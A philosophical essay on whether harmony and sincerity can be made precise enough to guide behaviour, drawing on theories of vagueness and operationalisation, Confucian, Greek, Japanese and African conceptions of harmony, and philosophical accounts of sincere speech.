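# Harmony, Sincerity and Other Culturally Specific Values: Can They Be Made Precise Enough to Guide Behaviour?

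## What does it mean to operationalise an ethical concept?

Several ethical traditions place harmony and sincerity near the centre of a good life. Harmony concerns how people, or the parts of anything, fit together. Chinese and Japanese write it with the same character, 和, read *he* in Chinese and *wa* in Japanese. Sincerity concerns the match between what people say or do and what they think, feel or intend. The Confucian term *cheng* and the Japanese *makoto*, both written 誠, overlap with sincerity but have much broader meanings. Hardly anyone objects to either value, but difficulties arise when people have to act on one. If a firm tells its staff to preserve harmony, for example, they still do not know whether to report a colleague's mistake.

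Operationalising a concept means turning it into something people can act on or check. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Gautam (2025), in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP*, describes a university seminar on language technology that uses "conceptualization" for defining an abstract concept and "operationalization" for building empirical measures of it, such as datasets and metrics. The wider meaning is more helpful for ethical concepts, because people can follow a rule about sincerity even if nobody has tried to measure sincerity.

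### Four difficulties that go by the name of vagueness

People who complain that harmony is "too vague" to guide anyone may mean any of four things, and fixing one of these problems does little for the others.

In the strict sense, a concept is vague if it has borderline cases. An apology is sincere if the person is wholly sorry and insincere if they feel nothing and want to avoid a fine, but someone who is somewhat sorry and also wants the quarrel to end is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. In the first, better evidence might settle the question, as when a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese calculates his body mass index. In the second, which the entry calls absolute borderline cases, no inquiry could settle it because the use of the word draws no line there. The ancient sorites puzzle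 about how many grains make a heap relies on cases of this second kind. The two kinds are easy to confuse when judging sincerity, because motives are hidden. A complete record of the apologiser's thoughts would reveal the motives but might still not settle whether the apology was sincere. A committee can set a cut-off, but it is then deciding how to use the word, and the entry suggests judging such decisions by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage they preserve.

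Context-dependence is a different problem from borderline cases. A man in pain who answers "fine, thanks" to a shop assistant is not being insincere, but he may be if he says the same to his doctor, because the standard for sincerity depends on the roles of the people talking. Specifying the context does not remove borderline cases. Even when "tall" is narrowed to "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", to use the encyclopedia's example, some men are still neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

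Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates. Väyrynen (2025), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives kind, tactful, boorish and cruel as examples, and contrasts them with thin concepts such as good and wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of calling Jane courageous, which both praises her and reports that she is willing to face risk. "Harmonious" works in the same way. A manager who counts no objections in a year of meetings has a description, but it fits a frightened team as well as a contented one. Philosophers dispute whether the description and the praise can be separated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many writers also hold that a thick concept can change from favourable to unfavourable with the context, as "harmonious" perhaps does when applied to an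 audit committee.

That leaves contestation. Two neighbours may agree on every fact about how a village dispute ended and still disagree about whether the ending was harmonious, because one thinks first of the absence of open quarrelling and the other of an arrangement that gives both sides a place and lets them keep their differences. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that such disputes can be genuine even though no argument will end them. He imagined a sport like skittles, with no points or referees, in which "the champions" are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to win over the other teams' supporters.

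On Gallie's account, people use a concept of this kind to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity. It also changes with circumstances in ways that nobody can prescribe in advance. People who use the concept know that others contest their use of it, and they have some appreciation of the criteria their opponents apply.

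Gallie saw the objection that the teams may be playing different games under one name, and he added two conditions to meet it. All the users must acknowledge the authority of a common exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could. Of Gallie's conditions, these two are the ones harmony seems least likely to meet. Two Confucians who disagree about *he* can argue from shared texts. A Confucian and a Californian divorce mediator may share only an English translation, in which case they are probably talking about two different things. Gallie is lenient about the exemplar, and for art he lets several independent traditions serve. He also admits that his whole defence is conditional, because in some cases the contest might wreck the activity that the concept is meant to praise, or do more harm than good.

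Not every contested concept is contested in this deep way. Gallie counted social justice among his examples, but the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) points out that John Rawls's theory of justice allows that people may one day agree on the criteria for a just society.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Even after a group has named its context, settled its disagreements and decided where to draw the line, a case can arise that its definition doesn't cover. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a term has open texture if there could be something for which neither the term's established use nor the facts determine whether the term applies. Waismann's example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. A more practical example is "mother", which seemed definite until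 medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up.

Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness but not open texture. We can stipulate that a man is tall from 1.835 metres upwards because we know roughly which heights are doubtful, but we don't know where to look for a case that nobody has imagined. Shapiro and Roberts observe that some of these cases arise when a presupposition fails, and that people can easily enough deal with them afterwards by deciding the new case, letting the word acquire two senses, or coining a term such as "gestational mother".

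Definitions of sincerity have presuppositions too. Suppose a greeting counts as sincere if the sender means it at the time. A woman schedules a birthday message to her brother every year for ten years and means every word, but they fall out in the third year and the fourth message still arrives. The definition doesn't settle whether that message is sincere, because it presupposes that people write, send and mean a greeting at the same time.

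The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the term "open texture" to law. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* (Hart, 1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. The rule plainly covers a bus, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart explains that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that their aim is therefore partly unsettled. They wanted quiet in the park, but they never weighed it against the pleasure of children with toy cars. When the case comes up, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite. On this view, writing a longer definition of harmony in advance would often mean deciding questions before anyone understood them.

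Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, thought Hart had conceded too little. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, retells Fuller's counterexample, in which some patriots want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller argued that no one could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, purpose matters even in cases that look clear. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different phenomena, and that Hart's is closer to ordinary vagueness in the law. Someone drafting a rule about sincerity has reason to worry about both phenomena.

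### From a concept to a requirement or a score

The two neighbours who disagree about the village settlement share the concept of harmony but hold different conceptions of it. A conception is one way of spelling out a shared concept. Justice, for instance, has retributive, social and procedural conceptions (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025, *Measuring the right thing*).

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example shows why choosing a conception of fairness has to come before choosing a measure. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its software for deciding who gets a loan is fair. It could compare the share of applicants in each group who receive loans, or compare false positive rates or true positive rates across the groups. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all cases no system can do best on all such measures at once, so even if the bank reports every figure, it still has to choose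 which to prioritise. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, equalising the share of loans gave many people in disadvantaged groups loans they could not repay, and the defaults often left those groups worse off. Equalising false positive rates avoided that disparity. They propose first asking what the concept is for in the given setting, then choosing the conception that serves this function, and only then breaking that conception into attributes that someone can measure and weight.

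Operationalising an ethical concept involves two kinds of work, specification and measurement, and either can be done without the other. Specification turns a general value into norms and requirements for a particular context, while measurement uses indicators of a concept to produce a score or ranking. Suppose a surgical team takes harmony to mean that people with different jobs each contribute what they know. A specification might require the surgeon to ask every member of the team for concerns before the first incision and to answer each one. A measurement might be the percentage of nurses who say in an anonymous survey that they would speak up.

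### Bridgman's operationalism

One approach is to treat a concept as nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman came to this view partly through his own experiments, in which he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before him. All the known gauges broke down at those pressures, so it was unclear what "pressure" meant there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) names Einstein's special relativity as his other stimulus. Einstein had seen that nobody knew what it meant for two distant events to be simultaneous until someone specified a procedure for judging it. In 1927 Bridgman concluded that any concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light were then, strictly, two concepts, though physicists could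 use one name for both so long as the results agreed wherever both procedures worked.

Applied to ethics, operationalism would mean that sincerity is whatever the sincerity test measures, and each new test would define a new kind of sincerity. Philosophers had largely rejected the doctrine by the mid-twentieth century. The most important objection for values is that if the measurement defines the concept, nobody can ask whether the measurement is any good. A questionnaire that gave practised liars top marks for sincerity would be right by definition. Carl Hempel objected that a separate concept for every procedure would fragment science and defeat the search for a unified account of nature. Critics also pointed to useful theoretical concepts that have no direct operational definition, and Bridgman himself granted that the wavefunction of quantum mechanics is connected to physical operations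 only indirectly.

It was also never clear what counts as an operation. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the doctrine is trivial if operations include reasoning on paper and too restrictive if they include only laboratory work. Bridgman came to agree that his formula went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had "created a Frankenstein".

A more modest practice survived. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, but did not deny that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads such definitions as partial and temporary statements of which indicators researchers will take as signs of a phenomenon, which they may later revise. People who operationalise a concept today mostly mean something like this. They treat the score as a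 proxy for the concept, and must still ask how well it measures that concept, a question psychologists call construct validity.

### Constraint, objective, ideal

Even a value with an agreed score can be used in a decision in more than one way. If it is a constraint, every acceptable option must score at least some threshold *t*, and scoring above *t* gives no further advantage. If it is an objective, the chooser takes the option with the highest score. If it is an ideal, a higher score is better and there is no threshold, but the chooser weighs each gain against whatever else matters.

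A hypothetical town council is choosing a procedure for its meetings. Its members have rated from 0 to 10 how harmonious each procedure would be, and the clerk has estimated how many decisions a month the council would reach with each one.

| Procedure | Harmony | Decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rules | 2 | 20 |
| Circulate drafts beforehand | 5 | 18 |
| Hear every objection | 6 | 12 |
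| Wait for full consensus | 9 | 4 |

A council that ignored harmony would keep its present rules. If harmony is a constraint with *t* = 6, two procedures pass, and the council picks the faster one, which is to hear every objection. If harmony is the objective, the council waits for full consensus. If harmony is an ideal, the council has to judge how much a step towards it is worth. If one point of harmony is worth two decisions a month, the totals, in the order of the table, are 24, 28, 24 and 22, so the council circulates drafts.

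A constraint works differently from an ideal with a very heavy weight. The constraint here selects hearing every objection. If harmony is instead weighed against decisions, that procedure scores higher than circulating drafts only when a point of harmony is worth more than 6 decisions, and higher than full consensus only when a point is worth less than about 2.7. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighing of this kind would select it.

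The role also affects how precise the score has to be. If the rating for hearing every objection fell from 6 to 5, that procedure would fail the constraint, and the council would have to use full consensus and make only 4 decisions a month. The same drop would not change the choice of a council that treated harmony as an objective, or as an ideal at the weight above. A constraint therefore needs precise scores near the threshold, where many cases of harmony and sincerity are likely to be borderline or disputed.

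Can harmony and sincerity be made precise enough to guide the behaviour of people, institutions or machines? Should designers use them as constraints that every acceptable option has to meet? Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other.

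## What does harmony ask for in the traditions that prize it?

Early Confucian texts define harmony (*he*) by contrasting it with sameness (*tong*), which can look like it. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, the *junzi* (a morally refined person) harmonises without seeking sameness, while the petty person seeks sameness and does not harmonise (13.23). Confucius does not explain the difference there, but two speeches by ministers in other early texts do.

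### Soup and water

In the *Guoyu*, a collection of speeches from the early Chinese states, Shi Bo holds that harmony brings new things into being and that sameness leads nowhere. According to Chenyang Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, Shi Bo was a scholar-minister towards the end of the Western Zhou period, which closed in 771 BCE. He argues on practical grounds that a single note gives people nothing to listen to and a single flavour doesn't make a meal. He adds that the good kings of the past married into other families, looked for wealth in every direction and chose ministers who would criticise them. China Youth Daily's *Harmony Begets New Things* (2025) still presents his line about harmony as advice to people in power to preserve what is particular about different people and things.

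The other speech comes from the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle of the following centuries. The Duke of Qi remarks that only his courtier Ju is in harmony with him. The minister Yan Ying replies that Ju is "in fact the same" as the duke and so cannot be in harmony with him (translation given in Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water*, 2013). When the duke asks what the difference is, Yan Ying answers with a recipe.

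A cook making a stew starts with different things, including opposites like water and fire. The cook strengthens flavours that are too weak and tones down those that are too strong. The right amount of salt depends on the fish, the plum vinegar and everything else in the pot. The finished stew has a taste that none of the ingredients has by itself, and it calms the heart of the gentleman who eats it.

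In government, Yan Ying continues, a good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the duke approves, which improves the plan, and what is right in a plan the duke rejects. Ju only repeats the duke's yes or no. Yan Ying compares this to seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat.

Yan Ying objects that Ju only repeats the duke's opinions, not that he lies. Even if Ju sincerely shares those opinions, the duke gains nothing by hearing them twice. Suppose the duke makes 100 proposals and 60 of them are sound. Ju agrees with all 100, so a proposal he agrees with still has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. Another minister accepts 54 of the 60 sound proposals and 10 of the 40 unsound ones, so a proposal that minister accepts has a 54 in 64 chance of being sound, or about 84 per cent. A minister who objected to all 100 would be as useless to the duke as Ju.

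Yan Ying gives a clear verdict on Ju, but his comparison with cooking offers no way to tell when a court full of argument has reached harmony. A cook can decide when the stew tastes right. A court has no such outside judge, and the ruler, who is a party to the argument, can dismiss the minister.

*Tong* is not always bad either. *How to Unite a Society with Divisions and Differences* (He 2020) argues from etymology and early texts against the usual reading of *tong* as sameness or unity, and points out that it was important in early Chinese political thought. Li accepts that harmony needs some sameness. The members of a stamp club have to share an interest in stamps, but the club will not last long if they all collect the same stamp. Li thinks that how much sameness is too much depends on the context.

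Not every accommodation of differences counts as harmony. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, distinguished harmonising with others through goodness from doing so through wickedness, which he called fawning. Anyone applying this distinction has to judge whether the thing people are getting along over is good.

### Li's account and Yu's

Li's later book, *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2014), is the most systematic attempt in English to explain *he* (harmony). Li holds that harmony comes in degrees and needs at least two parties, who are usually in tension with each other. Their relationship becomes more harmonious as they adjust their differences, reconcile their conflicts and create conditions in which all of them can live healthily. According to Chiu's *Tension and harmony* (2017), the book argues against the belief, common in East and West, that harmony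 is either static conformity or well-disguised conflict.

A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies Li's account of harmony to two roommates who both want the living room from eight to ten in the evening, one to do research and the other to watch television. The researcher could give up and watch television too, or ignore the roommate and take the room. Or they could divide the week, with three evenings each and a coin toss for Sunday. On Li's account, dividing the week is the most harmonious of these options.

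That verdict is easy because the other two options are so poor. Suppose the roommates also consider buying headphones and sharing the room every night, which annoys both slightly but gives each seven evenings. Li's definition does not rank the headphones against the timetable, because it includes both reconciling conflicts and healthy conditions for everyone, and one arrangement may do better on the first and the other on the second.

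Li lists five features of Confucian harmony:

- heterogeneity, since the parties differ
- tension between them
- coordination and cooperation
- transformation and growth, since the parties change through dealing with one another
- renewal, since no settlement lasts unless people keep working at it

Kam-por Yu, another philosopher of Confucianism, gives four features. Harmony is not complete agreement, nor is it unprincipled compromise. It balances one thing with another, and it combines acceptance with rejection, so that people accept the acceptable parts of something objectionable and denounce the objectionable parts of something acceptable. This last feature is close to what Yan Ying asked of ministers. Writers on the ethics of technology have since borrowed Yu's list.

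Yu's list includes a rule against unprincipled compromise, and Li's does not. Suppose two customs officers quarrel over bribes, work out a rota for taking them and revise it whenever trade picks up. They differ, are in tension and cooperate, and their arrangement grows and renews itself. Yu's rule excludes them. Li's account can exclude them only if the merchants count as parties whose healthy existence matters. Anyone who applies Li's account therefore has to decide who the parties are before judging how harmonious they are, and the five features do not settle that.

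Li is also unclear about what harmony has to achieve. Metz (2016), in *Confucian Harmony from an African Perspective*, finds three answers in the book. In some passages, the people in a harmonious relationship actually thrive. In others, harmony only creates the conditions for them to thrive. Elsewhere, Li admits that a philosophy of the whole risks sacrificing individuals to the whole. Metz thinks actual thriving is too much to require, because someone who dives into the sea to save a drowning swimmer has acted well even if the swimmer drowns. He also rejects sacrificing individuals. He thinks it would be wrong to kill one innocent person for their organs, even if this saved four others and left more harmony in society over the long run. Metz wants Confucians to relate harmoniously to each person, and he doubts that they should aim for the most harmony overall. His view seems right, and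 Li's ambiguity makes harmony less precise as a guide because the same act would be judged differently under the three readings.

### Why harmony is worth having

Li takes music as the model for every kind of harmony. The Notre Dame reviewer reads him as saying that beauty gives people one underlying reason to promote them all. The reviewer agrees that harmony is often beautiful, citing Confucius at seventy, who could do whatever he wanted without breaking the rules. But inner peace seems worth having mainly for itself, and it would be odd for the roommates to justify their timetable by its beauty.

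In *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State*, the philosopher David Wong (2025) instead treats beauty as a motive. He argues that the Confucian comparisons appeal to a sense of moral beauty, a kind of motivation that Western philosophy has forgotten. This may well explain why people come to care about harmony, but it does not answer the reviewer, who asked what justifies harmony, and it would not help the roommates choose between the timetable and the headphones.

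The reviewer also doubts that all forms of harmony share a single value. People want peace of mind for different reasons than they want peace in a family or between states, and they want balance in nature for different reasons again. Li could reply that Confucians link these levels. His 2008 survey describes a Confucian programme that starts with cultivating the person, then moves to managing the family, ordering the state and bringing peace to the world. But a calm person may help to make a calm family even if calm is good for different reasons in each. If the reviewer is right, a standard of harmony that works for families may not work for treaties.

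Some Confucians would look elsewhere for guidance. Leung (2021), in *Harmony as a Manifestation of the Central Confucian Concept of Benevolence*, argues that benevolence, *ren*, is the central value and that harmony is its product. Leung thinks Li relies on unrepresentative texts and gives too little weight to the Neo-Confucians of the Song and Ming dynasties. Leung also argues that benevolence has more content that can guide action. On this view, a manager who wonders how to treat a failing employee should ask what kindness requires, and harmony will follow if the answer is good. Metz sides with Li on which value is more basic, because benevolence holds between people while harmony can also hold within a person or between people and nature. That breadth is exactly what troubles the Notre Dame reviewer. Li's case for putting harmony at the centre and the complaint that harmony gives too little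 guidance both depend on how much the word covers. (The philosopher Li Zehou goes further and ranks harmony above justice, a claim that D'Ambrosio (2020), in *Li Zehou's "Harmony is Higher than Justice"*, examines.)

The Notre Dame reviewer also qualifies Li's claim that people create harmony rather than find it in a fixed order. In the reviewer's example, a busy cardiologist comes home at eight each evening and cooks while her husband, a freelance writer who is good at housework and enjoys it, watches television. Both believe housework is a woman's job, so they don't argue about it. One evening she faints from exhaustion in the kitchen. He realises his mistake and takes over almost all of the housework, and the family becomes more harmonious. The husband created a new way of life, but he did so by discovering that he had been wrong.

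### Harmony among people who want different things

Yan Ying and the duke disagreed about plans, but both wanted Qi to have a good government. In a modern city people disagree about what a good government or a good life would be, so it isn't obvious that the soup comparison still applies. Wong's *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) examines whether *he* is a workable ideal for societies whose members hold different moral ideals, and whether it is compatible with the freedom to think differently.

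Wong argues that harmony and freedom can support each other, although conflict between them is always possible. He compares *he* with the policy of Asoka, an Indian emperor of the third century BCE. In his edicts, Asoka asked followers of different religions to restrain their speech and listen to one another's teachings, but did not ask anyone to convert. He asked them not to praise their own sect or disparage others without good reason.

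In the 2025 chapter, Wong adds the value of accommodation to explain how disagreement can be part of harmony without destroying it. Accommodation, for him, is a willingness to maintain a constructive relationship with people despite serious and perhaps permanent disagreement. Two neighbours on opposite sides of the abortion debate practise it if they keep running the school fair together and campaign in ways that preserve their friendship. Wong also uses the Greek idea of *agon*, or contest, since people can compete hard within a relationship they both mean to keep.

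In Yan Ying's example, harmony succeeds when the minister improves the plan, but Wong's neighbours can achieve it without ever improving each other's views, as long as they remain neighbours. Wong's aim is more realistic for a plural society, though it leaves each neighbour to judge how much damage to the relationship a good cause is worth. Wong accepts that harmony and freedom can conflict, which suggests that no formula will settle this for them.

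### Harmonia, wa and ubuntu

The Greek word *harmonia* first meant a joint or fastening, such as those that hold Odysseus's raft together in Homer. It later came to mean the tuning of a lyre. In the fifth century BCE, the Pythagorean philosopher Philolaus held a view compatible with Shi Bo's, that only unlike things need *harmonia* to lock them together.

The Pythagoreans also made one kind of harmony exact. Two strings of the same thickness and tension sound an octave apart when their lengths are in the ratio 2:1, a fifth apart at 3:2, and a fourth apart at 4:3. Anyone can check these ratios with a ruler. This works because only the length matters and listeners broadly agree about what sounds right. But it also makes harmony depend on matching a fixed pattern, and Li says Confucian harmony does not.

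Plato applied the musical idea to people. In the *Republic*, a just person tunes the three parts of the soul like three notes in a scale, and a city is temperate when its better and worse members agree about which of them should rule. Harmony fails when one part takes over another's work. Aristotle thought Plato wanted too much unity and compared the mistake to turning a concord into a unison, which is nearly Yan Ying's complaint about Ju. Heraclitus, who came before both, found *harmonia* in the opposed tension of the bow and the lyre. The Greeks disagreed among themselves about harmony at least as much as they differed from the Confucians.

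Japanese *wa* has Confucian roots. The Seventeen-Article Constitution is a set of moral instructions to officials, traditionally credited to Prince Shōtoku in 604. It opens by telling them to value *wa*, in words that echo the *Analects*, and then to avoid contrariness. Yan Ying is unlikely to have asked that of a minister. But other articles tell officials not to resent people who differ from them, since neither side is certain to be wise or foolish, and to discuss important matters with many people before deciding.

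Modern Japanese organisations often reconcile these instructions by airing disagreement before the meeting. In *nemawashi*, a gardener's word for preparing a tree's roots before transplanting it, someone with a proposal visits colleagues one by one, hears their objections and changes the proposal. An observer who attended only the meeting would see everyone agree, as Ju did, and miss the earlier conversations, in which several colleagues might have objected as Yan Ying did.

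*Wa* clearly fails when there is an open breach, such as a feud or a faction. Villages in the Tokugawa period sometimes responded to a breach with *murahachibu*. The other households cut off the offending household from almost all dealings, though by the usual account they still helped it with fires and funerals. This may have kept the rest of the village calm, but it would be hard to call it harmony on Li's account, because one of the parties can no longer live well.

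The southern African word *ubuntu* refers to a human excellence that people achieve through their relations with others. Metz quotes the maxim "A person is a person through other persons" and Archbishop Desmond Tutu's description of social harmony as the greatest good. He claims that such ideas recur among many sub-Saharan African peoples and philosophers, but not that they are universal or unique to the region. In his analysis, harmony combines shared identity with solidarity. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and enjoy being part of it. They show solidarity when they help each other and care how each other's lives go.

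Solidarity and togetherness can each exist without the other. An anonymous donor shows solidarity with people who will never think of the donor as one of them. A regiment may have a strong sense of "we" while its older soldiers torment the recruits. Metz finds solidarity in Confucian ethics, in the form of benevolence, but thinks Confucian philosophers place less moral weight on togetherness. Li does allow that unfriendly parties can live in harmony.

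Metz also sees African and Confucian traditions differing over strangers and power. Many African villages took in travellers and gave them food and space that would normally have gone to family, while Confucians have tended to put family first. Traditional Confucians looked for harmony in unequal relationships, such as ruler and minister, father and son, or husband and wife, although the inferior could object and the superior had to act for the inferior's good. African writers on harmony more often favour sharing power. African kings commonly deferred to a consensus of elders, who were usually men, and the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu has proposed a political system that decides by consensus instead of majority vote.

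Metz presses this point against Li, who wants husband and wife to be equal but has elsewhere favoured political rule by the best qualified. If the wisest should govern the state, it is unclear why the wiser spouse should not govern the household. Li might answer that spouses differ less in ability than citizens do, but that is a claim about ability, which the definition of harmony does not settle.

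| Conception | What harmony joins | Where disagreement belongs | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *He*, in Yan Ying and Li | Parties who remain different | In the open, where it improves the plan | Echoing the ruler; a settlement that ruins one party |
| *Harmonia*, in Plato's *Republic* | Unequal parts in their proper order | Outside the question of who rules | One part usurping another's work |
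| *Wa*, in the Seventeen-Article Constitution and *nemawashi* | Members of a group and their superiors | In consultation before the decision | Open feuds and factions |
| African harmony, in Metz | People who share an identity and help one another | In discussion that aims at consensus | Division, ill will and subordination |

All four conceptions require more than one party, and none would count it as harmony if the parties set out to destroy one another. They differ most over cases where nobody complains. Suppose that every evening the roommate who likes television notices the researcher working and goes to her own room, and neither mentions it. Someone raised on *wa* might admire her tact. Plato could approve if the researcher were the wiser of the two and her roommate agreed that the wiser should decide. Metz would want to know whether they think of themselves as "we" and whether the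 roommate who leaves has any say in how they use the room. Li would probably suspect that she was doing all the adjusting, and Yan Ying would tell her to speak up.

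## Is sincerity one concept or several?

Suppose the researcher asks whether her roommate minds leaving the living room, and the roommate says "Not at all". Intuitively, this answer is sincere if she really doesn't mind, and most philosophers of language start from that idea. It runs into problems when speakers are mistaken about their own minds, and it barely applies to the Confucian and Japanese terms translated as "sincerity", which can describe someone who says nothing.

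### Saying what is on your mind

Asserting, promising and thanking are speech acts, or things people do by speaking. John Searle proposed in 1969 that each kind of speech act expresses a particular state of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention, and thanks express gratitude. On this view, people speak sincerely when they really have the belief, intention or feeling that their words express, and insincerely when they don't. Someone who says "I'll pay you on Friday" is sincere if they intend to pay on Friday, even if something later prevents them. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) describes this as the orthodox view among philosophers.

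The view needs a loose sense of "express", because if people could only express states they were in, nobody could speak insincerely. Eriksson uses the philosopher Wayne Davis's account, in which people express gratitude when they deliberately give others a reason to think they feel it. On this view, insincerity also differs from lying. A shout of "Hurrah" can be insincere, but it can't be a lie, because it doesn't report anything.

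Two of Eriksson's examples are problems for Searle's test of sincerity. Michael mistakenly thinks he likes cherries, and when asked about them he says "Cherries, yummy". Sara mistakenly thinks she dislikes vanilla ice cream. She wants to stop ice-cream production, but the factory guards keep out anyone they think dislikes vanilla, so she tells them it's yummy. On Searle's test, Sara is sincere and Michael isn't. Eriksson thinks this is the wrong way round, but grants that intuitions about such cases differ.

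D. H. Mellor had already suggested that a sincere assertion depends on what speakers believe they believe. Michael Ridge's version covers all speech acts. It counts an act as sincere if and only if the speaker believes she is in the state of mind that she believes the act expresses. In Eriksson's example, Elvis has offended Priscilla and feels shame but no regret. He says "Sorry", which he thinks is the word for shame. The second "believes" in Ridge's test allows it to count Elvis as sincere. Searle's test and Ridge's give the same answer whenever people know their own minds and their own language.

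Saint Athanasius passes both tests, even though he meant to mislead. His persecutors rowed up to him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. He believed what he said and knew that he believed it. Eriksson therefore describes a more demanding "communicative" sincerity, which adds three conditions to Ridge's. Speakers must want their listeners to learn their state of mind from their words. They must not want listeners to attribute to them a state of mind they think they lack, a condition Athanasius fails. And they must have good grounds for thinking they are in the state they express.

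Eriksson adds the last condition to handle the case of David, who keeps promising his wife that he will stop sleeping with other women and means it each time. Eriksson thinks that David's record undermines the sincerity of the promise, and that a spell in rehab might restore it. This stretches "sincerity" too far. David's wife has good reason to distrust him, but his fault is closer to recklessness than to insincerity, and Eriksson admits that it is hard to say how much justification a speaker needs. The condition about wanting to inform people also has an odd result. An innocent suspect who tells crooked police "I'm innocent", with no hope of convincing them, is not communicatively sincere. Eriksson accepts this and says that the suspect is sincere in another sense.

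Sometimes the question of sincerity doesn't come up. In an example from the philosopher Richard Moran, a student in an examination repeats the lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War without believing it. Moran thinks the student speaks insincerely. Eriksson replies that it would be strange for the teacher to complain of insincerity, since the examination tested only whether the student had understood the lectures.

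Kahane and Chan (2011), in *The trouble with being sincere*, list four replacements that philosophers had proposed for the simple belief test. These hold, respectively, that insincere speakers do not express their belief, do not believe that they have it, do not assent to what they say, and do not express any of these states. Eriksson doubts that there is one right answer. On this view, Searle's conception is useful in the theory of language, where it marks whether speakers have the attitudes they express, and the communicative conception is better suited to praise and blame.

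### Sincerity between people

The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas made sincerity part of a theory of how people cooperate by talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that a speaker makes three claims with every speech act: that its content is true, that it is right to say it in the circumstances, and that the speaker is sincere. A skater who is told "The ice is thin" could object that the ice is a foot thick, that the speaker has no right to give orders, or that the speaker is only saying it to get the pond to himself.

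People can argue about whether the ice is thin or who may give orders, but Habermas thought that argument could not settle whether a speaker was sincere. He thought listeners had to compare the speaker's words with the speaker's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a son who claims to care deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention. Andreas Dorschel questioned why there should be exactly three claims (truth, rightness and sincerity), since a listener might also reject an utterance for its volume or style. His objection doesn't affect the test for sincerity, which doesn't depend on the number of claims.

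In *Sincerity and Authenticity* (1972), the American literary critic Lionel Trilling defined sincerity mainly as "a congruence between avowal and actual feeling". He argued that Europeans began to prize this congruence around the time that the theatre flourished. He thought it comical to call the patriarch Abraham a sincere man, and held that Achilles neither has sincerity nor lacks it.

Congruence is harder to apply than it looks, because people can show less than they feel as well as more. Hamlet insists that his grief for his father exceeds what he shows. Trilling calls this a discrepancy, but few people would call Hamlet a hypocrite. Trilling also thought that French writers expected sincere people to admit their discreditable traits, while the English asked them only to communicate without misleading anyone. A reticent man could therefore meet the English standard without meeting the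 French one.

The philosopher Bernard Williams treated Sincerity and Accuracy as the two virtues of truth. *Truth and Truthfulness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes Accuracy as investigating carefully before believing something and Sincerity as expressing what one actually believes. A person can have one without the other. Pocius, in a dissertation on Williams, imagines an auditor who reports only true beliefs about a client's accounts but is too lazy to look at the statements that would give the full picture. The auditor deceives nobody but lacks Accuracy.

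Williams thought that sincerity at its most basic is plain openness, and that insincerity requires the extra work of adjusting what one says. Eriksson objects that people also blurt out things they don't believe, such as that there is milk in the fridge when they know there is none. Sincerity in Williams's sense is a disposition, so a single remark is weak evidence of it. Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, quotes him as saying that the considerations behind it "do not add up to a rule", and that people must rely mostly on judgement. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to write such a rule, because Williams was discussing assertion, which is the easiest case.

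### Cheng, xin and makoto

A bigot who believes every word he says could be sincere for Searle, Ridge and Trilling, but he could not be *cheng*. The fourth-century BCE philosopher Mencius held that people cannot make themselves *cheng* unless they understand what is good (*Mencius* 4A12). He works back to this from public life. Officials need the confidence of their superiors, which they won't get unless their friends trust them. Their friends won't trust them unless they please their parents, and they can't please their parents if they look into themselves and find that they are not *cheng*.

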